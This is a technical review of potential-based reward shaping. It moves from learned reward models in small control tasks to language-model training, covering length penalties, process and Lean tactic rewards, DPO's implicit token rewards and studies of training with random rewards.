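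Jenner and Gleave also trained reward models for both grid tasks, some on synthetic comparisons and some with AIRL on expert demonstrations. After preprocessing, the models trained on comparisons still looked very noisy, though the goal was usually somewhat easier to see. The AIRL models were further from the true reward, and preprocessing could not fix them. Because preprocessing had removed much larger distortions from the hand-written rewards, Jenner and Gleave conclude that the learned models differed from the true reward by more than a complicated but valid shaping. The models stored a separate number for every transition, so poor generalization by a network cannot explain the noise. Too little data on some transitions is a more likely cause.

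In the Mountain Car experiment mentioned earlier, one small neural network learned from comparisons based on the true reward. Another learned from comparisons based on the reward shaped with the optimal value function, to simulate people who give credit for progress. Both networks produced jagged rewards over five episodes of expert driving. Preprocessing simplified both reward curves, especially for the network trained on shaped labels, as one would expect if that network had absorbed the potential. The sparse measure worked better than the smooth one.

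Some noise remained in both cases. To check whether the search was at fault, Jenner and Gleave also ran it on the true Mountain Car reward with shaping added by hand. It recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant, for two simple potentials. For a more complex one, it simplified the reward but didn't fully restore it. They interpret the remaining noise in the learned models as genuine error. That is probably right for most of the noise, but a better search might have removed a little more.

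The evidence is mainly visual, and Jenner and Gleave don't measure how much of each model's deviation was shaping and how much was error. Since the true reward was known, they could have estimated this by comparing each model's plain Pearson distance, which reflects both shaping and error, with a canonicalised distance, which leaves out the shaping. A simplified reward also can't be used to judge how easy the original is to learn from. They warn that an agent trained on the learned reward may learn a different policy from one trained on its simplified version, even though the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

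These are early results on small tasks. The networks known to have learned from shaped labels, in Mountain Car and in Wulfe and colleagues' two environments, were all trained on labels shaped with an informative potential. Jenner and Gleave mention no reward model trained on randomly shaped labels, although it is unclear from their captions which labels were used for each row of pictures of the learned grid rewards.

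## Dense and random rewards in language-model training

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Researchers treat this as a decision process whose state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Each action is the next token, which is added to the text. The episode ends when the model writes an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example from a program that checks a mathematical answer or from a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Most training uses no discounting, so γ = 1.

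With γ = 1, shaping adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each token. If every finished text has potential zero, these amounts add up to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt.

A language model could play the corridor by writing R or L for each move. With the random potential (2, −1 and 3 at A, B and C) and no discounting, the text RRR receives a total shaped reward of −3 + 4 − 2 = −1. The text RLRRR, which includes a detour, also receives −3 + 3 − 3 + 4 − 2 = −1. Both have a true return of 1, from which shaping subtracts Φ(A) = 2.

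Developers usually also subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning. For each token, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the reference model's. Shaping doesn't affect this penalty and still changes every response's reward by −Φ(prompt), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) proves the undiscounted result for a related case, a controller that decides when a language-model agent should retrieve information, check its work or submit an answer. It also proves that a bonus for an operation such as checking can change the optimal policy. The experiments set the potential to zero, so the reported gains, such as 18.2 percentage points on a retail benchmark, come from training on task outcomes, not from shaping.

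### A test for dense rewards

Text only grows, so there is exactly one way to reach each state from the prompt. Any dense reward can therefore be written as a change in potential. Let Φ(s) be the total extra reward that the model collects while writing the text s. The extra reward for the next token is then Φ(s') − Φ(s), where s' is the text with that token added, so the potential-based form guarantees nothing by itself in this setting. The important condition is that the extra rewards add up to the same total for every finished response to a prompt.

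| Dense reward | Total added over a finished response | Can it change which response is best? |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a potential that ends at zero | Minus the prompt's potential | No |
| The final reward, spread over the tokens | Nothing | No |
| Fixed penalty per token | Grows with length | Yes |
| Score for each reasoning step | Depends on the number of steps and their scores | Yes |
| Change in a potential that ends at a score for the response | That score, minus the prompt's potential | Yes |

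### Rewards recovered from fine-tuned models

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to give high probability to the tokens of example responses. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The logarithm of each token's probability equals a reward r plus V(s') − V(s), where V is the value function of a maximum-entropy demonstrator. The corridor example used the same log-probability reward, but with discounting. Because V is zero at the end of the text, the log-probabilities and r have the same optimal policies when used as rewards.

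However, neither is a good training target. The demonstrator maximises r plus a bonus for unpredictability. If training includes the same bonus, the best policy is the fine-tuned model itself, so further training cannot improve it. Without the bonus, the best policy always writes the most probable response, which tends to be short because no token has a log-probability above zero.

Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability that an earlier version of the model, saved halfway through fine-tuning, gives each token from the fine-tuned model's log-probability for that token. The proof of invariance doesn't cover this difference. The halfway model's log-probabilities are a shaped version of a different reward, so subtracting them changes the task. The new reward is highest for responses whose probability rose by the largest factor in the second half of fine-tuning. If one response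 went from 50% to 60% and another from 0.1% to 2%, the second gets the higher reward (log 20 ≈ 3.0, compared with log 1.2 ≈ 0.18), although the fine-tuned model writes the first 30 times as often.

Li and colleagues limit the possible loss, but their bound is twice the maximum number of tokens times the largest error on any token. For responses of up to 1,024 tokens, a largest error of 0.01 allows a loss of about 20.

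They fine-tuned four models on 100,000 example responses and then trained them further with the new reward. One comparison isolates the effect of shaping by giving the model the same total reward either token by token or all at once at the end. The two versions have the same optimal policies because they differ by a potential-based term, whose potential is the reward collected so far and drops to zero when the text ends. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting model's responses to the fine-tuned model's on two sets of prompts.

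| Model | AlpacaEval, per token | AlpacaEval, at the end | Arena-Hard, per token | Arena-Hard, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 57.9% | 62.5% | 60.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.9% | 55.2% | 54.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 60.7% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 65.6% | 58.9% | 58.0% |

Token-by-token rewards had higher win rates in every comparison, but the gap was less than three points for every model except Mistral. Li and colleagues give no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

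Removing the halfway model from the reward lowered the win rates to between 40% and 51%, no better than the fine-tuned models that training started from. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the part of the method that changes the task. Adding an estimate of V to undo the shaping lowered the win rates by about 2 to 9 points, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimate.

### Length penalties and length values

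Long answers take more computation to produce, so developers sometimes train with a penalty that grows with length. This can give a shorter, less accurate answer a higher reward than a longer, more accurate one. Zhang and colleagues, whose length value model predicts how much text remains, tested a version of Qwen3-30B that other researchers had trained with such a penalty. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it averaged 5,599 tokens per answer with 51% accuracy, compared with 6,595 tokens and 60% for the original model.

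The length value model could provide a potential instead. When n tokens remain, it is trained to predict −(1 − γⁿ), which is close to −1 far from the end and rises to 0 when the text ends. Used as a potential, this prediction would immediately reward tokens that bring the end closer than expected, without changing which answer is best.

Suppose γ = 0.99 in this formula, and a model can answer in 100 tokens with 70% accuracy or in 200 tokens with 90% accuracy. The length values are −0.63 and −0.87. Adding them directly to the accuracy gives the short answer a higher total, 0.07 compared with 0.03. Shaping with a potential would add the same amount to both answers, so the long one would still score higher.

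Zhang and colleagues use the same discount factor γ in the shaping term and the length value, and assume that the task's return uses it too. But discounting itself favors short answers. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.37 after 100 tokens and 0.13 after 200.

A developer who kept 0.99 in the shaping term but trained without discounting would have the opposite problem. If the model predicted the remaining length correctly from the first token onwards, the long answer would receive about 0.77 more than the short one, by the earlier formula for mismatched discount factors. Undiscounted training should use Φ(s') − Φ(s) as the shaping term, although the formula for the potential can still use 0.99.

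### Scores for reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not just its final answer. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes two ways to obtain training data. People can mark which steps are correct, or a program can finish the solution many times from each step and record how often it succeeds.

Suppose each step of a solution earns a reward equal to the solution's estimated chance of success after that step. If the first step earns 0.7, the model can earn another 0.7 by adding a step that merely restates it. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer trajectories in this way.

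Training can instead reward each step by the change in the score, so restating a step adds no reward. The three steps then receive 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, where the last amount is the reward of 1 for a correct answer minus the previous score. The total is 0.6, or 1 minus the starting estimate. A wrong final answer would give a total of −0.4, so a correct answer still yields exactly 1 more than a wrong one.

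Kim and Yun take their scores from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A Lean proof is a series of instructions called tactics, and Lean reports which of them fail. In a valid proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1.

If training added up these scores, long valid proofs would receive more reward than short ones. Kim and Yun instead use each score only to adjust the probability of that tactic's first token, after subtracting from the score the share of attempts at the theorem that succeeded. The usual reward for the whole proof still applies to all tokens. Later tactic scores do not count towards earlier tactics, so the argument that shaping terms cancel does not apply.

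They trained a prover called STP-Lean on 10,000 theorems, with four attempts at each. The table shows how many problems in two test sets it could then solve within 64 attempts.

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole-proof reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| Both, with later rewards added up | 57.5% | 18.6% |

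The combination gained 1.3 points over the whole-proof reward on MiniF2F and nothing on ProofNet. With 32 attempts, it gained 1.4 and 1.2 points.

Kim and Yun claim no formal guarantee, but they show that the scores within any single proof can be written as changes in a potential that ends at zero. This potential differs from proof to proof. A true potential gives each state only one value, but this one must start at −2 for a valid proof with two tactics and at −10 for a valid proof of the same theorem with ten.

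*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that its reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Its potential is a model's score for the quality of the reasoning, set to zero for the prompt, so the added rewards add up to the score of the finished response. But the potential has to be zero at the end to leave the optimal policy unchanged, and its value at the start makes no difference. As a result, two correct responses with different scores no longer earn the same reward. This changes the task, although developers may well prefer better reasoning.

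### Learned shaping for human feedback

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) trains a small network to score whole responses and adds 0.3 times its score to the output of an ordinary reward model. The network learns from 64 auxiliary tasks, and its training favours scoring preferred responses above rejected ones.

Chu tested the method with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) on a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Over three runs, the added score raised average accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 44.5% to 53.4%, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 84.3% to 90.8%.

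Chu claims that the score preserves the optimal policy because a penalty during the network's training keeps the score close to a sum of changes in a token-level potential. Chu acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only if the penalty reaches zero. But any score for a whole response can be written as such a sum, so even a penalty of zero would not guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved unless the potential were also zero at the end of the response.

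If the potential ended at zero, shaping would add the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt. GRPO subtracts the average score, so that amount would cancel and the network would have no effect on training. The reported gains must therefore come from changing how the reward ranks responses. They may be real improvements to an imperfect reward model, but they are not evidence for policy-invariant shaping.

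Chu also argues that preserving the optimal policy means the score cannot reduce performance on average. Even correct shaping doesn't guarantee that, since a bad potential can slow learning.

### Normalisation and clipping

With token-level rewards, the effect of normalisation depends on whether it happens before or after the rewards are summed. If the rewards from each token to the end are summed first, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the total, whichever token the model chooses in state s. Li and colleagues prove that this leaves the average update unchanged in REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions with high returns more likely. Dividing all the totals by the same number then changes only the size of the update.

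Normalising each token's reward before summing them can stop the shaping terms from cancelling. Suppose shaping adds 3 to one token's reward and subtracts 3 from the next. If rewards vary more at the first position, and the program therefore divides the first reward by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, the shaping terms sum to −2 instead of 0. Subtracting an average from every token's reward also makes the total depend on the number of tokens.

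Clipping rewards can do even more damage, because a potential that rises gradually must fall to zero in a single step at the end. Suppose shaping adds 1 on each of three steps and subtracts 3 on the last, where a correct answer also earns a reward of 1. The last step then earns −2 if the answer is correct and −3 if it is wrong. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 turns both into −1, so right and wrong answers both total 2 and training no longer favors the right one.

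Clipping the potential is safe if the program always does it the same way, because the clipped potential is still a function of the state. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* prompts a language model for potentials between 0 and 1 and clips values outside that range. According to the paper, the shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of the outputs are out of range or malformed. Consistently clipped values don't cause this problem, but malformed outputs do, at least if the program skips the reward for that step or uses one value when the agent enters a state and another when it leaves.

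### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from a formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength β for departing from the reference model:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is a whole response, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

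R(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

When a judge compares two responses to the same prompt, only the difference between their rewards matters, so the last term cancels. DPO puts the first term into the logistic formula for comparisons and adjusts the policy until it predicts the judge's choices.

The comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to an added amount that depends on the prompt, as with the earlier judges who compared whole trajectories from a single starting state. This amount does not affect the best policy.

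A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so DPO's implied reward splits into one score per token. The same reasoning, applied to single tokens, gives

β log(π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s') − V(s),

where V(s) is the highest expected value of future reward minus future penalties. Each score is thus a token's reward shaped with V, or its optimal advantage with the penalty included, which resembles the regret reading of fine-tuning.

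Suppose β = 1 and the reference model opens its response with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. Opening with A always leads to a final reward of 1, and opening with B always leads to 0. V is log(0.5e + 0.5) ≈ 0.62 at the prompt, 1 after A and 0 after B. A therefore scores 0.38 and B scores −0.62. Every later token scores 0, so the opening token gets all the credit even though the reward arrives at the end.

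DPO's token scores estimate how much each token helps, provided that training has come close to the best policy. The policy and the scores would be the same if the reward of 1 came immediately after the first opening, so neither the scores nor comparisons of whole responses reveal which tokens a judge rewards.

### Random potentials and random rewards

A random potential gives each text a fixed number and changes the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, instead replace the true reward with a coin flip for each response, independent of the prompt and the text. Every policy then has an expected reward of 0.5, so every policy is optimal, including those that give wrong answers.

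If four responses receive 1, 0, 0 and 1, GRPO converts these rewards to 1, −1, −1 and 1 and makes the first and last responses more likely. The next flips may do the opposite, and on average each response receives zero. (If the program drew a random number for each response once and reused it whenever the model wrote that response, the model could learn to write the one with the highest number. That would be a task-changing bonus.)

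According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical language model, by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a different kind of clipping. GRPO limits how much a token's probability can change in one update, often to 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random updates may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen, this included reasoning in the style of code, which seems to help it solve mathematical problems.

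Wu and colleagues suspect data contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards might then only make the model more likely to recall memorised answers. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

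Chen and colleagues argue that neither explanation is sufficient. They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything directly. The bound may be loose in practice, because it grows as the smallest token probability shrinks, and language models give most tokens tiny probabilities. In their account, clipping makes the model's output more predictable, which does not improve accuracy by itself.

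Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards with Llama and QwQ models. Contamination of Qwen-Math alone would not explain these gains. The Llama result is the stronger evidence because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen. However, Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

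*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It also concludes that any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model. A higher score after training with a dense reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward contains information about the task. A stronger test would also train the same model with random rewards and compare the gains. None of the comparisons above for recovered rewards, Lean feedback or learned shaping includes a run with random rewards.
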